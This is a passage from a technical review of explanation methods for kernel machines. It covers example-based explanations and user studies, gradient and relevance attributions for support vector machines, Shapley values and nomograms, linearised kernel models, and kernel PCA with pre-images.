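SIC's support vectors are typical examples of their class, whereas those of a support vector machine are borderline cases. After every round of training, Wolf and colleagues group the feature vectors of each class into clusters and pick the real training image closest to each cluster's centre. All the support vectors have equal weight, and none counts against a class. In this respect SIC is closer to the simple rule of comparing average similarities than to a support vector machine.

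Wolf and colleagues show which parts of an image matter by using layers whose combined effect, for any given image, can be written as a single weighted sum over its pixels. This lets them map each similarity back to the pixels of both the new image and the support images, which partly solves the problem of invisible differences. In one support image for the class "person", two ceiling lights had high weights, and they suspect that the network had learned to detect eyes. In one support image for monitors, the keyboard also contributed to the similarity.

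The design lowers accuracy on some tasks. On 120 breeds of dog, SIC reached 83.46%, against 87.16% for an ordinary network of the same type. A network with the special layers but without support vectors reached 85.54%, so the support vectors seem to account for somewhat more than half of the drop. Compared with the ordinary network, SIC was slightly better on everyday objects (97.00% against 96.71%) and slightly worse on chest X-rays (79.13% against 79.78%).

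Wolf and colleagues call SIC's explanations faithful because they satisfy six axioms for feature attribution, which is a different standard from Jacovi and Goldberg's. One of the proofs has a gap, because it assumes that two models that always give the same output must have the same pixel weights. This is true of fixed weights, but SIC's weights change with the image. With two inputs, for example, the weights (x₂, 0) and (0, x₁) both produce the output x₁x₂, but the first attributes all of it to x₁ and the second attributes all of it to x₂.

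Their experiments with artificial birds are more convincing. The birds have five removable parts, so researchers can check whether the parts an explanation marks as important affect the output. SIC scored 0.72 out of 1 on this test. ProtoPNet, an older network that compares parts of images with learned prototypes, scored 0.24, but BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, scored 0.76. Wolf and colleagues suggest that SIC may make decisions easier for users to understand, but they did not test SIC with users.

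### Do training examples help people?

Other researchers have tested example-based explanations on people, though mostly for neural networks. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) says that the evidence on whether explanations help users is mixed, and that the link between an explanation's correctness and human understanding is largely untested.

Some studies ask people to predict what a model will do. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) showed 25 people typical situations for each action of a simulated driving agent and gave another 25 no explanation. Both groups then rated how safely the agent would drive in 20 scenes. Their ratings were similar for the ten familiar scenes, where the agent drove safely. For the ten scenes with new roads and obstacles, where it failed, the group that had seen examples gave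 more accurate ratings. Vamshi and Yang report no effect sizes in their text, and because the agent failed in every unfamiliar scene, the examples may just have made people more wary of anything unfamiliar.

An older and larger experiment shows how much such results depend on the mix of cases. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people to guess which of two labels an image classifier had chosen. Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would choose the same label they would. They guessed correctly 49.83% of the time, compared with 55.04% for people who saw both selected training images and heatmaps of the important pixels.

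| | No explanation | Training images and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses when the classifier was right | 85.26% | 78.90% |
| Correct guesses when the classifier was wrong | 32.54% | 43.98% |
| Correct guesses overall | 49.83% | 55.04% |

The explanations helped people predict the classifier's errors but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Overall scores rose because the experiment contained twice as many errors as correct answers. If people's accuracy on each kind of case stayed the same, explanations would lower the overall score for any classifier that is right more than about 64% of the time. For one that is right 90% of the time, the score would fall from 80% to 75%. Yang and colleagues also attribute the improvement in spotting errors on familiar categories to the heatmaps, so the training images may have contributed little to it.

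In other studies, people judge whether a prediction is right, which is closer to how they would use an explanation in practice. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, explained image classifiers with matching parts of training images and tested 60 people on each of two datasets. On ImageNet, people recognised 63.7% of the correct predictions as correct but only 44.7% of the wrong ones as wrong. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 61.1% and 29.4%, so people accepted about seven in ten wrong predictions. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, they would be correct 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the examples misled people or merely failed to help them.

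Part of the problem may be that people usually see examples only from the class that the model predicted. If a classifier mistakes one species of tern for another, its nearest examples of the wrong species will look convincing. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which people shown such examples accepted 81.5% of a bird classifier's wrong predictions. In its own study with 60 people, accuracy was 54.55% with examples from the predicted species alone and 64.58% with one example from each of several likely species. This is encouraging for kernel machines, because training examples from both classes already contribute to their predictions.

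People's opinions of the explanations may also be a poor guide to how useful they are. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 11 participants described examples as easy to understand and a fast way to compare applications. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that examples often increase people's reliance on a model even when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* draws a similar conclusion from earlier fact-checking studies, in which examples did little to help people judge claims.

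The most useful examples may not be those closest to the case being explained. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge whether a classifier had correctly identified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were not expected to know. Half of the predictions were wrong. One group saw the three nearest training images according to the network's own features, and the other saw three images typical of the predicted class. The group shown typical images judged 70% of the predictions correctly and took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for the group shown nearest neighbours. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

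The typical images probably helped because they made it easier to see that a misread digit, though similar to its nearest neighbours, doesn't look like a standard example of the predicted class. But Ford and Keane's formula chooses typical images by comparing training images with the median image of the class, not with the digit that the network is classifying. The nearest neighbours more faithfully show which training images the network treats as similar to that digit, even though they were less helpful for catching its mistakes.

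## The input features behind a wine-quality classifier

A list of similar training examples doesn't show which variables make them similar. Suppose a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.2 compares wines on eleven measurements, each in standard deviations. A training wine that differs from a new wine only in sugar, by one standard deviation, has a similarity of 0.82. Another training wine that differs by 0.3 standard deviations on all eleven measurements also has a similarity of 0.82, so the scores alone don't show that the first wine differs only in sugar.

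In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2022), Eberle, Büttner and colleagues recommend checking that similarities reflect meaningful patterns before training a model on them. Their method attributes a similarity score to pairs of input features. Other methods divide the whole prediction among the input features without explaining individual similarities.

### Gradients and mutagenic molecules

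A simple way to find out which variables matter is to change each one slightly and see how the output responds. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explain a prediction by the gradient of the predicted probability. A positive entry means that a small increase in that variable makes the positive class more likely. With a Gaussian kernel, the derivative of the model's sum f for variable d is

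∂f/∂x_d = -2γ Σ α_i k(x_i, x)(x_d - x_{i,d}).

Each training example adds an arrow that points towards the example if its dual weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative. Nearby examples usually add the longest arrows.

Baehrens and colleagues applied this to the Ames test, a standard laboratory test of whether a chemical causes mutations in DNA. They described each of 6,512 compounds by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 of the compounds, and computed gradients for the other 4,512. They ranked the substructures by average gradient. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures cause mutations, and nine of the ten came near the top, with an average rank of 19. The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, probably because very few compounds contain it. Five substructures known to reduce the danger had an average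 rank of 138, close to the bottom.

The gradients also showed an exception that an average would hide. Epoxide groups generally make a compound mutagenic, but their gradients were just below zero in steroids, while they were positive in almost all other compounds. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic, but nobody had given the model this information.

These results are good evidence that the classifier learned real chemistry. The gradient is the exact derivative of the model's output, so its accuracy doesn't depend on this evidence. But a derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, and a chemist can only add whole epoxide groups to a molecule.

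### Why gradients mislead near training points

The larger problem with gradients comes from the shape of the Gaussian kernel. Consider a support vector machine on two variables with one positive support vector at (2, 1) and one negative at (0, 0). Let γ = 1, let the dual weights be +1 and -1, and let the offset be zero. The machine's output is then

f(x) = exp(-‖x - (2, 1)‖²) - exp(-‖x‖²),

which has a bump near (2, 1) and a dip near (0, 0).

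At (2, 1) the output is 0.99, almost its maximum, but the gradient is only (0.03, 0.01), which suggests that neither variable matters much.

At (3, 0) the output is 0.14 and the gradient is (-0.27, +0.27). The first entry is negative because increasing the first variable moves the point further from the bump. But this sign is misleading as an explanation of the class, because with the second variable at 0, the machine predicts the positive class whenever the first variable is above 1.25. The high value of the first variable is therefore what makes the prediction positive.

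Baehrens and colleagues describe both problems. When the gradient is zero at the centre of a cluster, they suggest using second derivatives, which can identify the relevant variable but not the direction of its effect. For support vector machines, they substitute a Parzen window classifier rather than differentiate f. This classifier estimates the probability of a class as that class's share of the item's total similarity to the training examples, using the labels that the support vector machine gives those examples. On handwritten 2s and 8s, the two classifiers gave different labels to 2% of the test images.

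Choosing the width of the replacement's kernel involves a compromise. In one example, the width that best matched the classifier gave gradients of zero deep inside each class. A wider kernel matched the classifier less closely but gave more useful gradients, which pointed towards the other class. With an even wider kernel, some gradients pointed the wrong way.

### Rewriting the machine as pairs of support vectors

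Bley and colleagues avoid the replacement by rewriting the support vector machine itself as a small neural network. The network has one linear unit for every pair of a positive support vector u_i and a negative support vector u_j:

z_ij(x) = 2(u_i - u_j)·(x - m_ij) + (1/γ) log(|α_i| / |α_j|),

where m_ij is the midpoint between the two. If the weights are equal, the unit is positive when x is closer to the positive support vector. The first term is the squared distance from x to u_j minus the squared distance to u_i. The curved part, ‖x‖², cancels in this difference, which is why the unit is linear.

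The next layer takes a soft maximum over the positive support vectors, and the last layer takes a soft minimum over the negative ones. The soft maximum of a list of numbers a is (1/γ) log Σ exp(γa), which is close to the largest number when one clearly exceeds the rest. The soft minimum is -(1/γ) log Σ exp(-γa). Roughly, the network's output g(x) is positive if, for every negative support vector, some positive one outweighs it.

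It takes only a few steps to show that g has the same decision boundary as f. Let c_i be the size of support vector i's contribution at x, P the total for the positive support vectors and N the total for the negative ones. Without an offset, f = P - N. From the formula for z_ij, exp(γz_ij) = c_i/c_j. The soft maximum over i is therefore (1/γ) log(P/c_j), and the soft minimum of these values over j gives

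g(x) = (1/γ) log(P/N).

This is positive exactly when P > N, and so when f is positive. Bley and colleagues treat an offset as one more constant contribution, which counts towards P if positive and towards N if negative.

The rewriting replaces the difference between P and N with the logarithm of their ratio. Far from the training data, P and N both shrink towards zero and so does their difference, but their ratio can keep growing. The Parzen window classifier has the same advantage, since its log-odds are also the logarithm of a ratio of two sums of similarities. However, it weights all training examples equally and only approximates the machine, while g keeps the dual weights and reproduces every one of the machine's classifications.

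The drawback is that g and f can rank predictions differently by strength. In the two-variable example, f falls from 0.99 at (2, 1) to 0.14 at (3, 0), while g rises from 5 to 7. An explanation of g is therefore faithful to the machine's choice of class but not to its score, which matters if someone uses the score to judge confidence.

### From pairs to variables

To divide g among the variables, Bley and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from neural networks that passes the output backwards through the layers. They first share g among the pairs of support vectors. With their recommended setting, a pair's share is (c_i/P)(c_j/N), so support vectors with larger contributions count for more. They then treat the shares as fixed and give variable d the credit

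(x_d - η·m_ij,d) · 2(u_i,d - u_j,d)

from each pair, weighted by the pair's share. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets the reference point against which they measure x. At η = 1 it is the midpoint between the two support vectors, and at η = 0 it is the origin, which in standardised data is the average training example.

At η = 1, the total credit of a variable is the average squared distance from x to the negative support vectors along that variable, minus the average squared distance to the positive ones. Both averages are weighted by contribution. A variable supports the positive class if x is closer on that variable to the positive support vectors than to the negative ones.

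The result is easy to check by hand with a single pair of support vectors. At (3, 0), the first variable differs by 3 from the negative support vector and by 1 from the positive one, so its credit is 3² - 1² = +8. The second variable differs by 0 from the negative one and by 1 from the positive one, so its credit is 0² - 1² = -1. The credits add up to g = 7, and the method now correctly attributes the positive class to the first variable.

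With η = 0, the credits are +12 and 0. The second variable gets no credit because its value is zero, although it counts against the prediction when the midpoint is the reference. With η = 0.4, the credits are +10.4 and -0.4. The decision boundary is exact, but the division of credit among variables depends on the reference point, and the credits generally don't add up exactly to g. Bley and colleagues choose η by a rule that increases it with γ, because in their experiments η = 0 worked best for nearly linear machines and higher values worked best for more nonlinear ones.

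The sum over pairs of support vectors splits into one sum for each class, so 500 support vectors in each class require 1,000 terms rather than 250,000. According to Bley and colleagues, the calculation takes about as much compute as two evaluations of the original classifier.

### Tests on eleven datasets

To test the explanations, Bley and colleagues removed an item's variables one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranked highest. They replaced the removed variables with random values drawn to fit the remaining ones. They scored each step +1 if the predicted class was still the original and -1 if it had flipped, then averaged the scores. A lower average is better because removing the variables that matter should flip the class early.

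They compared their method with several others. Occlusion replaces one variable at a time with its average. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a variable's effect over all possible orders of adding the variables. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from the origin to the item. The remaining methods use the gradient at the item itself, either squared or multiplied by the input.

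| Dataset | γ | Bley and colleagues | Best other method | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 3 | 0.040 | 0.185 (occlusion) | 0.065 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.505 (four methods tied) | 0.036 |
| Car Evaluation | 3 | 0.058 | 0.023 (SHAP) | 0.021 |
| Catalyst | 3 | -0.116 | -0.186 (occlusion) | 0.077 |
| Concrete | 3 | 0.655 | 0.678 (two methods tied) | 0.031 |
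| Diabetes Risk | 3 | 0.234 | 0.318 (occlusion) | 0.048 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 3 | 0.354 | 0.494 (occlusion) | 0.039 |
| Raisin | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.601 (SHAP) | 0.020 |
| Real Estate | 10 | 0.385 | 0.383 (SHAP) | 0.044 |
| Rice | 1 | 0.696 | 0.647 (squared gradient) | 0.016 |
| Wine Quality | 10 | 0.277 | 0.326 (SHAP) | 0.020 |

The new method was best on six datasets, second on two and third on Car Evaluation, Raisin and Rice. It won by more than the dataset's largest standard deviation on four of the six: BreastMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST (both medical images), Diabetes Risk and Wine Quality. It also lost by more than that on Car Evaluation and Rice. Bley and colleagues note that SHAP and occlusion sometimes do better but call their advantage small. That remark doesn't cover Rice, where the simple squared gradient won by about three standard deviations.

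Both parts of the method seem to help. On every dataset, multiplying the input by the gradient of g gave better results than multiplying it by the gradient of f, and propagating relevance through the network improved the results further. The gains were largest for high γ, as expected if the bumps in f are the problem. A version for nearest-neighbour classifiers was best on nine of the eleven datasets.

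The comparison probably favours the new method somewhat. SHAP was run with only ten random orders of removal, which is very few for images with 784 pixels. Bley and colleagues also used the same removal score to choose their rule for η, although on separate artificial data. The score counts only changes of class, and g preserves the class exactly, so the score doesn't penalise the method for getting the strength of a prediction wrong.

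### Do the findings describe wine or the model?

Bley and colleagues then applied the method to about 4,900 white vinho verde wines from Portugal to find out which properties raise the predicted quality and which lower it. At least three experts graded each wine from 0 to 10, and its quality score is the median grade (Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues, 2009, *Wine Quality*). An earlier analysis, *Using data mining for wine quality assessment*, measured how a model's response changed as one variable moved through its range.

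They trained one machine with γ = 0.0001 and another with γ = 0.2 to separate wines rated above and below 5, and explained only predictions for wines outside the training data. The machine with the wide kernel showed essentially straight-line relationships. The one with the narrower kernel showed more complicated patterns:

- Moderate sugar generally raised predicted quality more than very low or very high sugar.
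- In wines with little chloride, intermediate sugar was best. In wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar steadily lowered predicted quality.
- Acidity raised predicted quality in sweet wines but seemed to lower it in wines with little sugar.

The last two patterns are interactions, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that nobody can detect an interaction from feature attributions alone. Bley and colleagues found these two by splitting the wines into high and low chloride, or high and low sugar, and comparing the credits between the groups.

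They suggest that sugar makes salty wines taste saltier and that sweetness and acidity balance each other. Both ideas are plausible, but the credits only explain how the machines make predictions. The same wines gave straight lines with one kernel and curves with another. Bley and colleagues don't report how accurately each machine predicted quality in this study, so it is hard to know which pattern describes wine better.

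The importance of each input is also uncertain because some inputs are related. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine Quality* also includes density and alcohol. Sugar makes wine denser and alcohol makes it lighter, so a machine can partly use density in place of sugar, which shifts some of sugar's measured importance to density. A different attribution method might also rank the variables differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

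A more specific weakness of the saltiness explanation is that wine seems to taste salty only above roughly 400 milligrams of chloride per litre, and Bley and colleagues don't discuss whether their high-chloride wines come near this level. The findings are best treated as hypotheses, which researchers could test by adding sugar to wines with different amounts of chloride and having people taste them.

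Their other case shows how much an explanation can depend on how researchers describe the data. They trained kernel ridge regression to predict the dipole moment of molecules, a measure of how unevenly electric charge is spread. One version described each molecule by the distances between its atoms, and another by a matrix that gives more weight to heavy atoms close together. In the two molecules they show, both versions gave importance to oxygen atoms at the edge, as basic chemistry would suggest, but the distance version relied mainly on long distances and the matrix version on short ones. The distance version was also more accurate, with average errors of 0.465 and 0.403 debye for the two groups of molecules, against 0.513 and 0.477 for the matrix version. For regression, the rewriting preserves the sign of a prediction but not its size, so the credits don't divide up the predicted dipole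 moment.

### Colour nomograms and Shapley values

Van Belle and colleagues divide f itself and try to show the whole model in one picture instead of explaining one prediction at a time. Their picture is a version of the nomogram, a chart from which a doctor can read the points for each of a patient's measurements and add them up to get a risk. A coloured bar shows the effect of each variable, and a coloured square shows the joint effect of each pair.

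The chart is exact for polynomial kernels up to degree two, and for any of the kernels they study if there are only two input variables. For a Gaussian kernel with more variables, it leaves out all terms that involve three or more variables. The Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor k_d = exp(-γ(x_d - x'_d)²) per variable, and each factor can be written as 1 + (k_d - 1). Multiplying out gives a term for every group of variables, and the term for three variables is (k₁ - 1)(k₂ - 1)(k₃ - 1). If two items differ by 1 on each of the three, this term is -0.65 for γ = 2 but less than a millionth in size for γ = 1/128, so the omission matters much less when γ is small.

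This explains why wide kernels are usually easier to chart, but width isn't always enough, because large dual weights can make small terms matter. Van Belle and colleagues trained two machines on a checkerboard pattern with a third, irrelevant variable. The Gaussian machine had a fairly wide kernel (γ = 1/16), but its dual weights could be as large as 100,000, and the chart matched its predictions on only 56% of the training points. The chart isn't exact for a polynomial machine of degree four either, but there it matched 99% of the predictions.

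In the two-variable example at (3, 0), the chart is exact. The first variable adds 0.37, the second subtracts 0.63 and the pair adds 0.40, which gives f = 0.14. The joint effect is as large as the first variable's, so neither variable's bar can be interpreted alone. Joint effects also mattered in a machine that Van Belle and colleagues trained on German credit data. For one applicant, extending a loan from 35 to 50 months lowered the points for duration by 0.84, but two joint effects added 0.73 and 0.89, so the longer loan made the applicant look more creditworthy.

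The charts also become crowded quickly as the number of features grows. The eleven wine measurements would need 11 bars and 55 squares, and a 784-pixel image would need more than 300,000 squares.

Mohammadi and colleagues keep the terms that the chart leaves out. Their method gives exact Shapley values for any kernel that is a product of one factor per variable, including the Gaussian kernel. To remove a variable, they set its factor to 1. The Shapley values divide each term equally among the variables in it. In the example, each variable gets half of the joint effect of 0.40, which brings the first to +0.57 and the second to -0.43. Researchers have also derived exact Shapley values for kernels that compare molecules.

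These values have the same signs as the credits of +8 and -1 from Bley and colleagues' method, but very different proportions, because the two methods divide different functions, f and g. The Shapley values are exact only for removing a variable by setting its factor to 1. This treats the new item as if it matched every training example on that variable, which is impossible when the examples differ on it.

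The exact calculation avoids sampling error, which can be large. With 50 variables, Mohammadi and colleagues found that estimates from 10,000 random groups of variables still had a total relative error above 1, and that it took 100,000 groups to reduce it to about 0.05. In tests where only 17 of 50 variables mattered, their method found the relevant ones about as well as its competitors or better, and took about two seconds per prediction, compared with around 30 for the sampling methods.

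### Kernel solutions in the original variables

In *Interpretable Kernels*, Groenen and Greenacre (2025) look for one fixed coefficient per variable, as in ordinary regression. They show that a weighted sum of the original variables can reproduce a kernel model's predictions exactly on the training data if there are at least as many variables as training examples and the data matrix has full rank.

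Under these conditions, a weighted sum can reproduce any list of numbers, including random ones, so an exact match is not evidence that the kernel model is close to linear. When there are more variables than examples, many sets of coefficients produce the same match. Groenen and Greenacre's formula then gives the set with the smallest sum of squares, so the kernel affects the coefficients only through the model's predictions.

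The match also doesn't hold for new items, for which the kernel model's predictions are still nonlinear. Groenen and Greenacre predicted the sugar content of apples from 255 variables based on measurements of light, with 119 apples for training and 60 for testing. Over 100 random splits, the kernel model and its linear version had the same median error on the training apples (0.323), but the kernel model did better on the test apples in about 62 of them.

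With fewer variables than examples, the linear version is only approximate even on the training data. Groenen and Greenacre used the amounts of 48 groups of gut bacteria to predict Crohn's disease, with 650 people for training and 325 for testing:

| Model | Median error, training | Median error, test |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel logistic regression | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Its linear version | 17.3% | 20.0% |
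| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

The linear version behaves much more like ordinary logistic regression than like the kernel model, and its coefficients are roughly the ordinary ones scaled down. They can show which differences in bacteria are generally associated with the disease, such as more *Dialister* and less *Roseburia*. But they leave out the nonlinear patterns that presumably make the kernel model more accurate.

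## Kernel PCA of handwritten digits

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the inputs, whereas the models so far learned from labels or measured outcomes. The first principal component is the direction in which the inputs vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. An analyst can describe each item by its position along a few components instead of all its original variables. Each component is a list of weights, one per variable, so a person can read it. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, a component has 256 weights and can be displayed as an image. But data often lie along curves, which a straight component cannot follow.

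In *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) performed PCA in feature space and tested this method, kernel PCA, on handwritten digits. Kernel PCA can capture curved structure in the data, but its components, unlike those of ordinary PCA, do not come with a weight for each pixel.

### Components as sums over training examples

Suppose for now that the mapped training examples φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n) average to zero. The variance along a direction v of length 1 is the average of ⟨φ(x_i), v⟩². Every direction that PCA finds satisfies

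μv = Σ ⟨φ(x_i), v⟩ φ(x_i),

where μ is n times the variance along v. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of mapped examples, so v must be one too. We can write v = Σ α_i φ(x_i), with α_i = ⟨φ(x_i), v⟩/μ. The dot product of φ(x_i) with v is then Σ_j α_j k(x_i, x_j), which is entry i of Kα, and this gives

Kα = μα.

The weights therefore form an eigenvector of the kernel matrix, a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and μ is the matching eigenvalue. The squared length of v is αᵀKα = μ Σ α_i², so scaling the weights until this equals 1 gives v the right length. The position of a new point x along the component is

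⟨φ(x), v⟩ = Σ α_i k(x_i, x).

This is the same kind of sum as a kernel machine's prediction, so it also splits into contributions from training examples. Unlike most support vector machines, kernel PCA almost never gives many examples a weight of zero. An example's weight is its position on the component divided by μ, so the examples at the two extremes have the largest weights in absolute value. The signs are only relative, because v and -v describe the same component.

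The mapped examples rarely average to zero, and their mean cannot be computed and subtracted directly in an infinite-dimensional feature space. Schölkopf and colleagues centre the kernel matrix instead. They subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix. The weights of a centred component add up to zero, so centring shifts the weighted sum of kernel values for a new point only by a constant.

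For the points 0, 1 and 3 from the three-point model, with γ = 0.5 and no labels, the first kernel component has weights 0.452, 0.319 and -0.771 and accounts for 74% of the variance. It separates the point at 3 from the other two. For a new point at x = 1.5, the three contributions are 0.147, 0.281 and -0.250, and adding the constant -0.134 puts the point at 0.044, near the middle. A second component, with the remaining 26% of the variance, separates 0 from 1. Ordinary PCA would find only one component because the data have one variable, but kernel PCA can find almost as many components as there are training examples.

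### Patterns that come from the kernel

Schölkopf and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two variables. In one test the points lay around the parabola y = x², with random noise added to y, and the kernels were powers of the dot product up to degree four. The first component increased steadily along the curve for every degree, including degree one, which is ordinary PCA, so this doesn't require a kernel. The higher degrees bent the lines of equal value to fit the data better. They also gave a third component, which seemed to pick up the noise and had about 3% of the variance for degree two.

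The other test used three round clusters and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 10. The first two components separated the clusters. Components three to five split each cluster in half, and components six to eight split them again at right angles. Together, the eight components divided the three clusters into 12 regions.

*Data spectroscopy* (Shi, Belkin and Yu, 2009) explains where such cuts come from. When clusters are far apart relative to the kernel's width, the similarity between them is almost zero, so the leading components of the whole data set are close to those of the separate clusters. Before centring, only the top component of a cluster has the same sign everywhere. The others are orthogonal to it, so each is positive in one part of the cluster and negative in another, however uniform the cluster is.

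This accounts for all eight components in the example. Each of the three clusters contributes one component that distinguishes it from the others and, because the data are two-dimensional, two that split it in half. That would make nine, but centring removes one of the distinguishing components, because once two clusters are identified, the remaining points must be the third. This leaves two components that separate the clusters and six that split individual clusters.

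Components that mark real groups can also come after components that cut a single group. Shi and colleagues show that the leading components may describe one cluster several times and miss another, because a cluster's eigenvalues grow with its share of the data. An exact formula gives the eigenvalues for round Gaussian clusters. With the widths in this example, a component that cuts a cluster has about 15% of the eigenvalue of the component that marks it. If one cluster held 95% of the points and another held 5%, the first two components would both cut the large cluster, and the small one would appear only in the third.

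Kernels can also bend a straight line. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied points spaced evenly on a line from 0 to 1, with a similarity of exp(-distance). Their method, multidimensional scaling, draws a map of items from the dissimilarities between them. For kernels that depend only on distance, kernel PCA is equivalent to this method applied in feature space. For a point at position t, the first two coordinates are approximately

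sin(3.67(t - ½)) and cos(6.39(t - ½)), up to scale and a small constant.

The sine increases along almost the whole line, while the cosine is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. The points are evenly spaced and form no groups, but someone who looked only at the second coordinate might conclude that the middle points are a group distinct from both extremes. The horseshoe bends because the kernel shrinks long distances more than short ones. This makes the distance between the ends less than the sum of the steps between them, whereas on a straight line the two are equal.

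Diaconis and colleagues found two horseshoes in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often the pair disagreed in 669 roll calls. The first component separates Republicans from Democrats and has an eigenvalue of 0.132. The next two components, with eigenvalues of 0.008 and 0.006, each spread out the members of one party. The bend in each horseshoe is an artefact, but the split between parties is real, and the order along each horseshoe mostly agrees with published ratings of how liberal the members are.

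Even the order of the members reflects whether they vote alike, which is related to ideology but not the same thing. The Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht had the same liberal rating, 15%, but ranked 248th and 373rd. Each had taken the liberal side in three of the 20 votes used for the rating, but never in the same vote.

### Thousands of components for ten digits

Schölkopf and colleagues tested kernel PCA on the US Postal Service database, which contains 9,298 images of handwritten digits from envelopes mailed in Buffalo. They computed the kernel matrix from 3,000 training images, trained a linear support vector machine on the resulting components, and tested it on 2,007 other images. Their kernels were again powers of the dot product. The table gives the percentage of test images that the classifier got wrong.

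| Components | Ordinary PCA | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| 128 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 256 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 512 | – | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,024 | – | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 2,048 | – | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The lowest error rate was 4.0%, using 2,048 components from a polynomial kernel of degree five. Ordinary PCA reached 8.6% at best, and it can extract only 256 components because the images have 256 pixels. The 4.0% is the lowest of 46 results on the same test images, so it is probably slightly optimistic, but that can't explain a gap this large. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, applied directly to the images, also reached 4.0%.

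The number of components is a serious problem for interpretability. A patient person could study 32 components, but with 32 the best kernel (degree three) still had an error of 8.1%, only slightly lower than ordinary PCA's with 128. The most accurate version has 2,048 components with 3,000 weights each, or about six million numbers. A degree-five component is also a weighted sum of products of five pixels, and there are about ten billion such products, too many for anyone to read. Schölkopf and colleagues say that polynomial kernels have a very clear interpretation in terms of these products, but this is true only of the definition.

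There is a shorter explanation of the same classifier. Its linear stage multiplies each component by a coefficient and adds up the results. Since every component is a sum over the same 3,000 training images, so is the total. If c_j is the coefficient of component j and α_ij is the weight of image i in that component, then the score is

Σ_i (Σ_j c_j α_ij) k(x_i, x),

plus a constant. The components drop out, and what remains is one contribution per training image, as in any other kernel machine.

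### Why a component usually has no picture

A picture of each component would be easier to read than its weights. Drawing one requires a pre-image, an input z whose image φ(z) is the given point in feature space. Exact pre-images usually don't exist. For example, the squared dot product on two variables has the feature map φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂), which sends (1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1, 0). The point halfway between these two images, (½, ½, 0), has no pre-image, because the input would need two non-zero coordinates whose product is zero. The images of all possible inputs form only a curved surface in the three-dimensional feature space, and most weighted sums of points on that surface lie off it.

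The mismatch is far greater with the Gaussian kernel. *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1998) describes each input as a single bump centred on that input. The feature space contains all weighted sums of bumps, but only single bumps have pre-images. Dropping some of an image's components causes the same problem. Every φ(x) has length 1, since k(x, x) = 1. Ignoring centring, dropping components shortens the vector, so the result can't equal φ(x) for any input x. *Preimage problem in kernel based machine learning* also notes that only a few elements of the feature space have a valid pre-image.

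Pre-images are also not always unique. The squared dot product kernel maps x and -x to the same point in feature space, so a picture and its negative can't be told apart there.

### From feature space back to pixels

Since exact pre-images are rare, researchers look for approximate ones. Mika and colleagues search for the input z whose image is closest to the target point. Call the target Σ ρ_i φ(x_i), where ρ_i combines the positions of the original image on the components that they keep with the weights of training image i in those components. For a Gaussian kernel, minimising the distance to the target is the same as maximising Σ ρ_i k(x_i, z). Setting the gradient to zero gives

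z = Σ ρ_i k(x_i, z) x_i / Σ ρ_i k(x_i, z).

Because z appears on both sides, they start with a guess, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess until z stops changing. The answer is a weighted combination of training images, in which those close to z usually count most and some weights can be negative.

The answer can depend on the starting guess. Suppose the target is the average of φ(0) and φ(3), with γ = 0.5. Starting from z = 1, the iteration goes to 0.55, 0.16 and 0.05 and settles at about 0.04. Starting from 2, it settles at about 2.96. The two answers are equally close to the target in feature space, but each resembles a different training point. The iteration also becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, in which case Mika and colleagues restart it from a different guess.

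They tried this on postal digits, with 300 training and 50 test images of each digit. When they reconstructed a 3 from more and more components, ordinary PCA approached the particular 3 in the original image, while kernel PCA produced what they call a more "prototypical" one. With more than about ten components, ordinary PCA reconstructed clean digits more accurately. Kernel PCA removed noise better, with a mean squared error lower by a factor of 1.6 for Gaussian noise and 1.2 for randomly flipped pixels. This comparison used the number of components that worked best for each method on the test images, which was 32 for ordinary PCA and 512 or 256 for kernel PCA.

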